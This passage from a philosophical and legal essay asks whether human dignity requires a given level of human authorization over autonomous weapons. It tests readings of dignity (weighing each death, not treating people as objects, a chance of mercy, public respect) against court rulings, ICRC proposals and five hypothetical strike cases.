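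*Woodson* applies best where war most resembles an execution, as when officers spend days deciding whether to kill one particular man. It also supports Shany and Shereshevsky's fear that autonomous weapons will turn a permission to attack lawful targets into the use of "the full extent of permissible force" against all of them. The North Carolina law similarly turned a power to impose death into an obligation. The parallel is imperfect, because a commander can refuse to launch the weapon or narrow its target profile. But the legislature could also have refused to pass the law, and the Court did not think this discretion protected the defendants.

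### Too much or too little

Anyone who holds that a human must weigh each death faces a dilemma, and most critics of autonomous weapons would not want either result.

One possible requirement is that a human weigh each person's death individually. An artillery crew shelling a trench or a pilot bombing a barracks knows nothing about the individuals inside. Even soldiers who see the enemy face to face seldom weigh his life. Lin observes that we don't ask soldiers to consider the gravity of their actions each time they pull the trigger, and that very few of them think of the enemy as an individual with hopes and fears. At most, he writes, they consider whether the target is legal. If dignity requires individual weighing, most lawful attacks on combatants violate it, whether or not a machine is involved.

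A critic of autonomous weapons could accept this. Because other weapons compromise dignity too, Sharkey advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker warns in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) that an ethics of war built on such exalted ideals almost inevitably ends in pacifism, and that states will not follow it. Pacifism may be correct, so Baker's warning does not refute the dignity objection. But a pacifist has no special complaint against autonomous weapons and no reason to set a threshold of human control, since no amount of control would make the killing acceptable to him.

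Now suppose a commander's general decision is enough. A commander who orders drones to stop a battalion from crossing a valley has considered whether stopping it is worth killing for, and knows that enemy soldiers will die. If this counts as weighing their deaths, mission-level authorization satisfies dignity, and the dignity objection rules out only commanders who launch weapons thoughtlessly. Lin suggests that the necessary reflection might even take place when people design the weapons, which would be an even weaker requirement.

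An obvious compromise is to require that someone weigh deaths of a particular kind. The commander would have to consider the killing of, say, armed soldiers who enter a strip of land at night, though not the killing of any one of them. That would make class-level authorization the threshold. But it leaves open how narrow the kind must be, since a commander can think hard about "armed soldiers in this strip tonight" or about the broader "enemy soldiers helping the battalion to cross". A reasonable minimum is that he foresaw deaths of the kind that occurred, because nobody can weigh what he has not thought of. This would exclude a mission in which the weapon chose targets he never imagined, but it would still permit one in which he had listed the possibilities and accepted them all.

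### Ways to escape the dilemma

Heyns seeks a middle position, in which some human must have applied judgement at some point close enough to the killing. Without that closeness, the requirement would be trivial, since someone thought about every minefield before laying it. In his example, a military commander is in a building with civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful, but a weapon that went inside and killed only the commander would spare the civilians. Heyns thinks humans could have meaningful control over such a weapon, in part because a human had identified the target, the space was confined and the weapon would strike soon after deployment.

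These conditions seem sensible, but they do not obviously follow from the need to weigh a death. A decision made shortly before the strike is better than one made a month earlier because the decider knows more. In the flawless case, however, the weapon would detect any change that made the strike unlawful. The only new facts that could matter are ones that might lead a person to spare a lawful target, such as that the battalion is already retreating and killing its engineers would achieve little. Closeness would then matter because it preserves the chance that someone will hold back.

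Shany and Shereshevsky answer that dignity requires only that a human could have refused, which avoids both sides of the dilemma. Ordinary soldiering is acceptable because even a rifleman who shoots without reflecting could have refused. Mission-level authorization isn't enough, since a commander who launched a weapon hours ago and cannot recall it can no longer refuse a particular engagement. The standard would therefore require a person who can stop each engagement but need not approve it. If that person has only a limited time to act, this is level 4 on Noel Sharkey's scale, which Sharkey rejects.

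It is hard to explain why the power to refuse must last until the engagement, since the commander could have refused to launch. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that after the launch the outcome is fixed and a predetermined chain of events plays out on the battlefield. But outcomes also become fixed in ordinary war, for example when a gun crew fires a shell that will take a minute to land. And launching an autonomous weapon leaves much open, including whether any enemy will enter the area. Heyns makes nearly the opposite complaint, that such weapons are to some extent unpredictable. The launch fixes the rule by which the weapon will respond, not the outcome. Perhaps people have a claim not to be killed by a fixed rule, but the best support for that claim is *Woodson*, which required someone to actually consider the person.

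Shany and Shereshevsky would let other considerations override the requirement if autonomous weapons greatly reduced harm and suffering. They also admit that their argument would weaken if engineers built a weapon that sometimes refrained from lawful attacks as a human might, though they add that this restraint would follow a script. So even on the clearest version of this reading, the threshold would depend partly on how well the machines perform.

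Someone might instead say that war lowers the demand for individual consideration without removing it. Heyns suggests something like this when he notes that the law of war, unlike human rights law, does not limit killing to cases of imminent threat, but that urgency still plays some role. On this view, soldiers owe the enemy as much consideration as circumstances allow, so an officer planning a raid for next week owes more than a soldier in an ambush, who has no time to weigh anything.

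This view is attractive, and it explains why *Woodson* is so demanding, since a state with a prisoner in custody has no reason to hurry. But its standard varies with the time available, so it does not set a fixed level of authorization. It also has trouble with attacks that armies have plenty of time to plan. Officers may spend a week preparing to bomb a barracks without considering any of the soldiers inside as individuals. If dignity required that consideration, the bombing was wrong. If knowing that the building housed enemy soldiers was enough, it is hard to see why the same kind of knowledge would not be enough for a commander who spends a week defining a class of targets for an autonomous weapon.

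### The five cases

The table applies three versions of the requirement to the five test cases, assuming that nobody supervises the weapon after launch in (a), (b), (d) and (e).

| Case | Did a human weigh this person's death? | Did a human deliberate about the attack? | Could a human refuse just before the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The cleared mission | No | Yes, about stopping the battalion | No |
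| (b) The approved class of persons | No | Yes, about soldiers entering the strip | No |
| (c) The hurried approval | No | Hardly | Yes |
| (d) The named person | Yes, two weeks earlier | Yes | No |
| (e) The radar and its crew | No | Yes, about radars | No |

If a human must weigh each person's death, only (d) is acceptable, even though no human approved the strike when it happened. Case (c) is unacceptable, even though a human approved the individual strike. Weighing someone's death requires knowing who he is, so this version of the requirement rules out approval of a mission or a class. But it does not require engagement-level authorization, which a human can give without weighing the death. The version that requires only some deliberation oddly reverses these results. It allows approval of missions and classes, and the hardest case to accept under it is the hurried officer, the only human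 in the five cases who approves the strike itself.

In case (c), the officer might object that analysts had already studied the man's file, and that a whole staff can do the weighing. That is a fair point if the analysts asked whether he should die. But if they asked only whether he belonged to an enemy force, they assigned a person to a class, as the jurors in North Carolina did. Since the officer's twenty seconds of checking added nothing to this, no one weighed the man's death.

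Shany and Shereshevsky reach a different verdict because the officer keeps the formal power to refuse. They argue that someone who follows an AI system's recommendation has chosen to follow it, much as soldiers under heavy pressure still have enough agency to bear criminal responsibility. They also doubt that people always defer to machines, citing an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn in which members of the public trusted highly trained humans more than highly trained AI, but poorly trained AI more than poorly trained humans. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI had analysed the intelligence. These results count against the idea that deference is inevitable, but neither study tested soldiers approving dozens of strikes a day. An officer who knows only that the target is male can refuse, but has almost no information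 that could give him a reason to. Heyns's requirement that the power to refuse be real, and not an illusion created by speed, seems the better standard here.

Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether an officer had weighed a person's death. Baker expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or by remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, only the people who operated it will know whether a human made the decision. He concedes that a person can violate a right in secret, as a peeping Tom does, but finds it awkward to regulate war on the basis of wrongs that nobody can see. The problem is worse if dignity requires weighing the death, because a record of approval would not show whether the officer had thought about it.

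Case (d) raises the question of whether a careful decision can go out of date. Heyns would probably have doubts about this weapon because it searches for two weeks, and he approves of the weapon in the building partly because it strikes soon after deployment. But *Woodson* suggests a more lenient answer. A court meets the requirement by considering the individual offender, and the judge does not have to weigh his life again on the day of the execution, though a pardon remains possible until the end. For a loitering weapon, the equivalent of a pardon would be the ability to call it back if the officers changed their minds. That requires a radio link and someone watching for reasons to recall it, but not a second approval. If the weapon can't be recalled, the officers have still weighed the commander's death, and any remaining complaint is about the lost chance of mercy.

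In case (e), nobody weighed the deaths of the three soldiers operating the radar, but nobody would have weighed them if a human crew had identified the radar and fired a missile at it. The rule of proportionality doesn't require the commander to consider those deaths either, since it doesn't count harm to enemy soldiers. Any complaint the soldiers have that is specific to the autonomous weapon must therefore rest on something other than nobody having weighed their deaths.

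## Dignity as not being treated as an object or a data pattern

The three soldiers at the radar might have a different complaint. The commander wanted to destroy the radar, the weapon searched for its signal, and the soldiers died as if they were parts of it. This complaint relies on another reading of dignity, which forbids treating a human being as a mere thing. F now means that the people responsible for a killing treat the victim as a person. Critics of autonomous weapons think this is impossible when a weapon fires at a pattern in its sensor data.

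### Kant's formula and the hijacked aircraft

The idea comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. He held that some things have a price and can be replaced by something else, while human beings have dignity, an inner worth that has no equivalent. They have it because they can recognise universal moral principles and act on them. He also held that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time. A patient uses a surgeon, for example, but the surgeon has agreed to operate and has aims of her own.

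Kant's rule forbids using people as tools, and it also forbids ignoring that they are people. Killing an enemy soldier usually removes an obstacle rather than using him, since his killers would have been just as well off if he had stayed at home. The objection to autonomous weapons therefore has to be that killing him with one ignores that he is a person.

Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court explained this guarantee in terms close to Kant's. The state may not turn a person into a "mere object" by calling into question his status as a conscious subject with rights. The case concerned a law passed in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a small aircraft and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The law allowed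 the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop him. Six people who often flew complained that the law let the state deliberately kill the victims of a crime.

The Court struck the provision down, partly because the constitution didn't let the armed forces use military weapons in such emergencies. It also held that the provision violated the dignity of the passengers and crew, who could do nothing to influence events and whom the state would kill to save others. The Court rejected the arguments that these people would die soon anyway, that they had accepted the risk by boarding, and that they had become part of the weapon. It held that the last argument treats them as "part of a thing" and so denies their humanity.

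It reached the opposite conclusion about the hijackers. If they were alone on board, shooting them down would not treat them as objects, because it would hold them responsible for what they had freely chosen to do. They could also save themselves at any time by giving up their plan.

Under this law, only the defence minister or a deputy in the government could give the order, and only after the armed forces had tried to warn and divert that particular aircraft. The Court still found that the state would be treating the passengers as objects, even though a member of the government had to authorize each engagement. On this reading of dignity, even engagement-level authorization, the finest level, does not guarantee F.

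The Court distinguished between victims by their responsibility, and the method of killing played no part. That makes the judgment hard to apply to soldiers. A volunteer who plans an invasion resembles the hijackers, but a conscript may have had little more choice than the passengers. The Court did not have to consider this because its ruling concerned deployments outside a state of war. The judgment is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, though it is good evidence that the object formula can decide a hard case.

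### How critics apply the formula to autonomous weapons

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn make the most direct use of this idea. They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but argue that programming a robot to kill a human being is "to treat a rational being as if it were merely an object". Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes this passage in a critical article on the ICRC's blog. Johnson and Axinn locate the wrong in giving a machine the ability to "decide" to kill, so their objection would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes. But a crew that programs a cruise missile also arranges for a machine to kill someone, so the argument works only if, as Asaro and Heyns also assume, the weapon really decides. Johnson and Axinn themselves put "decide" in quotation marks.

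Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons should put dignity first. Campaigners usually argue that the machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer agree, but they think this is a poor basis for a ban, because engineers might solve the problem and because it implies that killing combatants with such weapons is acceptable. They argue that combatants have dignity too, and that the weapon reduces any victim to "a data point in an automated killing machinery" that has no conception of what taking a life means. They conclude that humans must always make decisions of life and death. In a note, they say that how humans should keep enough control to do so is beyond the scope of their article.

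In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) explain what this reduction involves when the weapon uses artificial intelligence. Engineers train the software on labelled images, such as images of people they have classed as enemies. When the software later receives an image of a man, it processes him as numbers for each pixel's brightness and colour, then assigns him to a category with a percentage confidence. If that percentage is high enough, the weapon attacks. The result may have little to do with who the man is, what he does or what he intends.

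Renic and Schwarz connect this with older forms of systematic killing. American commanders in Vietnam measured success by counting enemy dead, and their soldiers came to see almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. Concentration camp guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles. Renic and Schwarz think such cases show most clearly how classifying people can stop others from recognising them as individuals, which also happens in milder forms. They don't claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

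The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that seeks a ban, calls this process "digital dehumanization". The term means that machines reduce people to data, which then forms the basis for decisions that harm them. It can therefore apply to police or border software as well as to weapons. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Maya Brehm, quotes the same complaint, that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

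### A uniform is also a pattern

A target profile reduces a person to a few features, but a rifleman who fires at an enemy uniform also goes by features. If the reduction is what violates dignity, all these arguments depend on human approval somehow undoing it.

The border guns that resemble case (b) are a good test. As far as the ICRC (2021) knew, guns of this kind selected human targets automatically but fired only when a person authorized it by remote control. It added that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to let many remote-controlled weapons fire on their own. If an army made that change, the sensors, the target profile and the man in front of the gun would all stay the same, so the profile would capture no more of him when a person authorized the shot than when the gun fired by itself.

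A remote human operator can see the target as more than a match. The operator knows that someone in uniform belongs to an army and is also somebody's son, while the software has only the features it detects. This is probably the best case for having a human authorize each engagement on this reading of dignity, but it depends on what the operator sees and how he looks at it. An officer who gets a name, a score and 20 seconds has little more to go on than the software does.

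A human who watches an individual target for a long time may still not recognize him as a person. Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source on the people whom the United States hunted with armed drones. The source said that such a person was just a "selector" to an analyst, and that after following him for long enough, analysts no longer used his name. Renic and Schwarz also note many accounts of drone operators who found the work intimate and distressing, so people involved in targeting may come to see a target as a person or as a data point.

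Class-level authorization adds less. A commander who approves attacks on armed soldiers in enemy uniform thinks of the people she will kill only under that description. Unlike the weapon, she knows that they will be human beings, but only in general, as an artillery officer does. So here too, either both of them treat their targets with dignity or neither does.

The content of a target description may matter more than whether a human or a machine applies it. Soldiers wear uniforms partly so that the enemy can tell whom it may lawfully attack. Article 36 compares this with the American practice of "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men who showed characteristics associated with terrorism. Humans took part in all of these strikes, before and during the use of force, but critics still objected that the categories didn't match the legal ones and put civilian men of military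 age at particular risk. Article 36 finds it especially hard to justify sorting people by features they cannot easily change, such as their sex, rather than by the insignia they wear.

This suggests a more modest version of F, in which the features used to select a man to be killed must amount to a reason that someone could give him. "You were an armed soldier crossing our line" is such a reason, but "Your movements resembled those of people on our list" is either not a reason or not a good enough one. Article 36 supports something close to this when it insists that humans must be able to explain intelligibly how an algorithm got from its input to its classification.

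Under this version, some strikes that humans approved one by one are wrong, and some that they approved only as a class are permissible. It doesn't rule out mission-level authorization, in which the software composes the description itself. The software could compose one that makes sense, such as "engineers who are repairing the bridge", without any human having endorsed it in advance. The requirement therefore limits what a target profile may contain but does little to settle how much a human must approve.

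### Pop's criticism and the replies

Pop complains that critics of autonomous weapons invoke dignity without explaining how the weapons violate it. She considers two traditional meanings. In Kant's tradition, dignity is the special value that people have because of their autonomy. Pop loosely takes autonomy to be the capacity to make one's own choices, though Kant meant the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles. An autonomous weapon that kills someone against his will destroys that capacity, but so does a missile, an air strike or an ordinary bullet. Pop found no argument that satisfied her that autonomous weapons are worse in this respect.

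The other tradition treats dignity as high rank. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, for instance, argues that modern societies extend to everyone the respect that people once owed only to nobles. On this view, being killed by something of lower rank, such as a machine, could be an insult. Pop answers that dying from an animal attack or a virus would then also violate dignity, which seems absurd. She also points out that most critics of the weapons say they mean something else by dignity. She recommends dropping the term from the debate until people agree on what it means.

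Rosert and Sauer answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that the laws of war already rely on ideas whose meaning is disputed, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering, and that nobody proposes to abandon them. This is a fair reply to people who reject dignity because it has no agreed definition. But it doesn't answer Pop's main point that the conclusion about autonomous weapons doesn't follow even after someone chooses a definition.

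Renic and Schwarz come closer to meeting it. They concede that a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may carry the same explosive and cause the same injuries. They argue that dignity depends on the process of targeting, not its effect, and that people deserve not to be targeted by systems that cannot weigh their moral worth. This does distinguish autonomous weapons from bullets, but only by requiring that someone weigh the victim's worth, which armies rarely do for enemy soldiers. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that armies have always sorted enemies by uniform and insignia, and think their objection is strongest in counterterrorism and in cities, where uniforms are little help. It is weaker against a flawless weapon that attacks only soldiers in uniform, although they doubt that war will ever offer such clear conditions.

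The German judgment provides another reply to Pop, who assumes that if dignity rests on autonomy, every killing offends against it equally. The Court found that shooting down hijackers respects them as persons, while shooting down their passengers does not. Pop's assumption is therefore too broad, because some killings can treat the victim as an object while others don't. But the Court's distinction had nothing to do with the weapon, so Pop's opponents would still need to show that a soldier who is a legitimate target for a rifleman becomes a mere object when a machine selects him.

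### A limit on what machines may target

If human approval does not stop a weapon from reducing people to data, the obvious remedy is to keep people out of target profiles. A weapon that searches only for missiles or radars does not represent anyone as a set of features. This reading of dignity therefore leads more naturally to a rule about targets than to a required amount of human control.

In August 2026, the ICRC proposed such a rule in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, which met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), was about to hold its final session. The group's draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and its drafters had removed an earlier provision that limited the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC wanted both the ban and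 the limit. It proposed to prohibit weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. Autonomous weapons could still attack objects such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The ICRC gave three reasons for the ban:

- It is difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk serious violations of the law, against civilians and against wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. The violations might include giving no quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors.
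- Police and security forces might use them, although human rights law generally allows lethal force only as a last resort.
- Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire or modify them.

The reason for confining the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, is that other objects can change status before the weapon strikes. In the ICRC's example, an army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers and then returns it to civilian use.

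None of these reasons mentions dignity, and the first would not apply to a weapon that never made mistakes. The second and third would still apply, but they concern police and criminals, so they do not explain what would be wrong with using a flawless weapon against enemy soldiers on a battlefield. Rosert and Sauer's warning about the campaign applies here too.

Ethics played a larger part in earlier ICRC documents. According to a passage quoted in the notes to its 2021 position, the ICRC in 2018 named the loss of human dignity, along with the loss of human agency and the diffusion of moral responsibility, as a concern that might rule out anti-personnel systems. In the main text of the 2021 position, it proposed banning them "in light of ethical considerations to safeguard humanity", and mentioned the protection of civilians and defenceless soldiers second. In its longer 2025 legal paper,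 the ICRC put ethical questions outside the paper's scope, but still concluded that the ban was necessary partly because these weapons are ethically unacceptable.

This does not show that the ICRC has given up the ethical argument. The August paper was a drafting proposal for diplomats working under a treaty on the laws of war, and it refers in general terms to ethical concerns. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that dignity is not a crucial point of reference in that forum. Still, the August paper is not evidence that dignity requires the ban. The ICRC's precedents do not support that claim either. States banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ICRC attributes this to the indiscriminate harm that anti-personnel mines had caused.

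### Soldiers inside the target

A rule about targets gives different results in the test cases than a rule about authorization. In case (b), the border weapon targets armed soldiers, so the ICRC's ban would prohibit it however carefully the commander had defined the class. In case (a), the drones break both of the ICRC's rules. They target the engineers directly, and the ICRC classes a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross as military only because of its location, purpose or use.

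Case (c) falls outside the proposal, because a human approves the strike and the ICRC does not count software that only advises humans as an autonomous weapon. Yet the man on the officer's screen is about as close to a data point as anyone in the five cases. Case (d) is harder to place. The weapon's profile represents one person, which the proposed wording would forbid. But the ICRC also wrote in 2021 that an autonomous weapon can be recognised by asking whether a person chooses the specific target, and in (d) officers chose the target by name after studying his file for days. The object formula gives no strong reason to prohibit (d), since he is the only victim in the five cases whom anyone considered as an individual.

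Case (e) is the most difficult for the view that a ban on targeting people protects their dignity. The ICRC's proposal would allow the attack, subject to its other limits on area, duration and supervision, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. The target profile does not reduce the three soldiers to data, but only because it leaves them out, and they die because of where they were sitting. The German Court's description of the passengers as "part of a thing" seems to fit these soldiers at least as well as it fits anyone a machine recognises as a soldier.

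One answer is that the crew resemble the hijackers more than the passengers. They are operating equipment that helps their side kill. They could also save themselves by switching the radar off, since a Harpy-like weapon attacks only radars that emit signals. But they probably don't know the weapon is there, and if they are conscripts, they may not have chosen to be there. This answer would also defend case (b), since the soldier who enters the strip is carrying a weapon and could have stayed out.

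Another answer is that the commander aims to destroy the radar, and it would make no difference to her if the crew were away. This argument is convincing for an isolated radar but much less so for an armoured troop carrier, because the soldiers inside are usually the reason for attacking it. The profile then describes a vehicle but serves as a proxy for people. The ICRC and SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, conceded in 2020 that the ethical concerns about targeting humans could also arise for military aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people inside. Article 36 likewise holds that many of its objections apply to weapons aimed at objects, though it thinks some uses might be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined.

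Rosert and Sauer set the problem aside. They count the Harpy as an existing autonomous weapon, but write that their concern is the spread of autonomous targeting to other, offensive uses, not older systems of this kind. That is a sensible priority for a campaign, but it leaves a gap in an account of dignity, because the Harpy's victims have the same worth as anyone else's. A rule that consistently applied "part of a thing" would also have to exclude occupied tanks and warships as targets, leaving autonomous weapons with little to attack except missiles, drones and unattended equipment.

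## Dignity as a chance of mercy, and as respect shown in public

A rule about target profiles would not have saved the three soldiers at the radar, but a person who could see them might have. Perhaps they were teenagers, or were packing up to leave, and an enemy who had them in his sights would have let them go, though the law did not require it. A weapon that homes in on a radar signal cannot spare people for such reasons, and some critics think that is why using it wrongs the people it kills. On their reading of dignity, the feature F that every killing must have is that someone could have chosen to spare the victim.

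The claim is that a person should not die in a way that leaves no room for mercy. Soldiers do not owe their enemies mercy, since nobody can demand it, but someone killed by a machine loses a chance of survival, perhaps a tiny one, that a human enemy would have left him.

### Why Zając accepts only the argument from mercy

*No Right To Mercy* (Zając, 2020) examines four arguments from dignity, assuming that the weapon obeys the law of war. Zając, a philosopher, sees no special wrong in autonomous weapons, but he partly accepts one of the four arguments.

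One argument is that the machine selects its victims arbitrarily. Zając replies that a process that reliably identifies people whom soldiers may lawfully attack must be responding to legally relevant features, so it can't be arbitrary. If the process is unreliable, the objection is that it is illegal. He also rejects the argument that the weapon treats people as objects. Human soldiers attack an enemy as a threat, he writes, and a robot would do this no more than they do. It might do so less, because it has no life to protect and could take risks to capture people. A third argument is that a machine does not appreciate the value of life. Zając holds that combatants have a right to certain treatment from the enemy but no right to certain thoughts, which nobody could check anyway.

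That leaves mercy, which Zając defines narrowly as a decision to spare a combatant whom soldiers would be entitled to kill. He points out that soldiers can only attack or not attack an armed enemy who keeps fighting. So a demand for respect that goes beyond the law and makes a difference to the enemy must be a demand that soldiers sometimes hold their fire. Zając thinks this demand underlies most intuitions about dignity and autonomous weapons. He concludes that, of the four arguments, only the one from mercy is both valid and impossible to reduce to a complaint about illegality or bad consequences.

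Defenders of the other arguments could answer that a killer's thoughts matter even if they don't affect what he does. Zając has not disproved this. But a threshold for armies has to concern something people can arrange and check, which is easier to do with mercy than with an attitude.

### Why he finds it too weak for a ban

Zając's main example comes from the American Civil War. During the Confederate evacuation of Richmond, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant saw the enemy army escaping across a bridge and did not bring up artillery. He later explained that he "had not the heart" to fire on defeated, fleeing men, and that he hoped to capture them soon. For the next week those men fought Grant's troops in some of the most desperate combat of the war, while Grant worried that the Confederates would get away and become guerrillas.

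Grant's mercy therefore put his own soldiers at risk. Unlike a private, he knew the wider situation and had the legal authority to impose that risk. Zając infers that low-ranking soldiers who spare enemies do more harm than good on average if their side is in the right, and should not be fighting at all if it is in the wrong. Autonomous weapons would replace these low-ranking soldiers. He suggests that we admire mercy largely because soldiers who spare armed enemies also tend to treat prisoners and civilians well, a connection that need not hold for machines.

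He allows for exceptions. He thinks that in the First World War both sides were in the wrong and many soldiers were conscripts, so it made sense to spare an enemy who posed no immediate threat, and the habit could grow into a local truce. He is also troubled by child soldiers. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, once served in a small unit watching a village where the Taliban were active. The other side used a child of about six as a spotter. Leaving the child alive meant failing in the mission and perhaps facing a much larger force, but the soldiers never treated killing the child as a real option. Zając adds people forced to fight by threats to kill them and their families.

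His remedy is to change the rules of engagement, the orders that set when a weapon may fire. An army that puts machines at the front risks fewer of its own soldiers' lives, so it can take the risk of capturing such people. He also expects that nobody would send children or untrained conscripts against autonomous weapons for long, just as armies gave up cavalry charges after the invention of the machine gun. That expectation is optimistic, since armies kept sending infantry against machine guns for years.

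Grant's case shows that mercy can do harm. But the dignity claim is that each victim should have a chance of mercy, and the average effect of mercy does not settle whether he should. That harm is also a stronger objection to banning a whole category of weapons than to a modest requirement on how armies use them. A consideration too weak to justify a ban might still justify requiring a camera and a stop button. Zając says in a note that arguments from dignity could in theory support regulation short of a ban, though he does not believe they do, but his case against mercy deals mainly with the ban.

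### Why approval is not enough

To show mercy, a person needs a reason to relent, so he has to see the people in the line of fire or learn about them in some other way. He has to do this while he can still stop the weapon.

Approving a strike guarantees neither. Suppose an officer approves an attack on a building and the missile takes an hour to reach it. This is engagement-level authorization, but if nobody is watching the building or can divert the missile, nobody can spare the people inside. Or suppose a border gun fires by itself while a soldier watches through its camera and can switch it off. The soldier can show mercy even though he approves none of the shots. The requirement is stricter than Shany and Shereshevsky's, since someone with the power to refuse must also know something about the person targeted and have a little time to act on it.

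Mercy can also be shown to many people at once. Grant spared many men with a single decision, knowing only that they were beaten and running away. A commander about to launch an autonomous weapon could hold back for a similar reason if she knew as much about the people it would find. With class-level or mission-level authorization she usually doesn't, because they have not yet appeared. The argument from mercy is therefore stronger against a long search over a wide area than against a short one over ground she can see.

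In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) responds to critics who complain that nobody can plead with a robot. He argues that a machine designed to preserve life would stop once people threw down their weapons, and that surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to humans, who sometimes abuse and torture prisoners. This is a good answer about surrender, but it doesn't show that a machine could be merciful in Zając's sense, because that kind of mercy is for people who have not surrendered.

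Engineers could go further and program the weapon to spare, for example, anyone who is running away. Its restraint would be more dependable than a soldier's, and the person who wrote the rule would have made a merciful decision. But the weapon could not respond to a reason that nobody had thought of in advance, whereas Scharre's unit needed no rule to spare a six-year-old lookout. How much this matters depends on how often such unforeseen reasons arise, and on whether one thinks a person has a claim to an enemy who can respond to them.

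### Weapons whose users never see their targets

Gunners who fire at map coordinates and soldiers who lay mines may never see the people they kill. Zając notes that submarine warfare leaves little or no opportunity even to surrender. So the demand for a chance of mercy, like the demand that someone weigh each death, would rule out much of modern warfare along with autonomous weapons.

One possible reply is that someone other than the person who fires could show mercy. An observer who directs artillery may see the men it is about to hit and can call it off. This reply applies to some shelling, but not to a barrage on a supply road at night.

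A defender could instead say that the wrong is taking away a chance of mercy that people would otherwise have had. A gun that replaces a sentry does this, while a Harpy that replaces an ordinary anti-radar missile does not. This fits the critics' particular horror of robots that do the work of infantry. But it makes the threshold depend on what the army would have done instead. If the army would have mined the border, the gun takes no chance of mercy from the people who cross. An army could even lower its own threshold by first replacing its sentries with mines, which is strange for a principle about the worth of the people killed.

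The argument also favours some weapons that other critics dislike. An operator who watches a man for hours through an armed drone's camera has more opportunity to spare him than a gunner does, even from another continent.

In the five test cases, mercy gives these results:

- In (a), no human sees the engineers on the bridge, so nobody can spare them.
- In (b), the same is true of the soldier who enters the strip. A watcher with a camera and a switch would remove the complaint, and the commander could go on approving only the class.
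- In (c), the officer is the only person in the five cases who looks at an individual just before the strike, but he knows too little to be moved.
- In (d), the officers had days in which to relent and knew their victim well. They could not know what he would be doing two weeks later. If he had lost faith in the war and was walking away from his headquarters without surrendering, nobody would be there to notice.
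- In (e), nobody could have spared the radar crew, but the same would be true if a pilot had fired an ordinary missile from beyond the horizon.

If only the loss of an existing chance of mercy counts, (b) is probably wrong and (e) probably isn't. The verdict on (a) depends on whether the army would otherwise have sent infantry or bombed the bridge.

### Sending a robot as an expression of disrespect

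The philosopher Robert Sparrow focuses on what a killing expresses, rather than on whether the victim might have been shown mercy. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he follows Thomas Nagel in holding that even people who try to kill each other in war have a relationship that requires each side to respect the other's humanity. Sparrow argues that sending a robot to do the killing expresses profound disrespect.

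Sparrow thinks that killing people with autonomous weapons shows disrespect because of how people understand the act. He compares it with mutilating corpses. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, and their views change, but an act really does show disrespect to the dead in a society that regards it as mutilation. Sparrow likewise holds that widespread revulsion at autonomous weapons is sufficient reason to try to establish a ban, though he admits that the revulsion may fade as the weapons become familiar.

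On this reading, a killing has F if people do not generally understand it as an expression of contempt, and the threshold is the coarsest level of authorization at which that is true. Approval can then matter even if it changes nothing for the victim. A hand-signed condolence letter means more than the same letter with a printed signature, and a human signature on a strike may work the same way. Researchers could also find the threshold by asking people.

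Zając objects that combatants have no relationship with each other in almost all modern combat, and that the victims of an aggressor should not have to form one with him before they may fight back. In an early draft of his article, Sparrow described the robot's targets as being treated like vermin, and Zając answers that nobody offers vermin a chance to surrender or gives them medical care. These are good replies to the claim about relationships, but they are weaker against the claim about public understanding, because conventions need not be consistent. People may see killing by robot as insulting but not killing by shell, although both are equally impersonal.

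The more serious objection is that Sparrow only defers to convention. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to him in 2016 that factors unconnected with moral truth can sway public opinion, so ethicists should not let public opinion decide the matter unless a sound moral distinction supports it. If a country's soldiers thought it degrading for a woman to kill them, that would give their enemies no reason to keep women out of combat.

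But some conventions do deserve respect from people who don't share them. An army that buries enemy dead according to the enemy's own rites honours them, even if it thinks the rites are superstition. The difference seems to be that the rites are a small burden and wrong nobody. Sparrow's argument gives a reason to require a human signature if that is also a small burden. The reason looks weak if the requirement means that more civilians or soldiers die, because a duty to avoid giving offence rarely outweighs a duty to save lives.

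It is also unclear whose understanding of respect counts. Burial rites suggest it should be that of the people killed and their society, but then the threshold for human involvement would change with the enemy. If the attackers' understanding counts instead, an army could remove the insult by getting its own public used to the weapons.

### Haiden on how people express respect

Haiden, in an essay shortlisted for a 2025 prize, argues that killing by machine troubles people because machines lack consciousness. The difficulty cannot simply be that machines don't think, he says, since an advanced one might reason at length about how to preserve life. But it would feel nothing, and it could not recognise that a person has his own point of view. Haiden traces human dignity to consciousness too, so he describes the problem as non-conscious violence against conscious beings.

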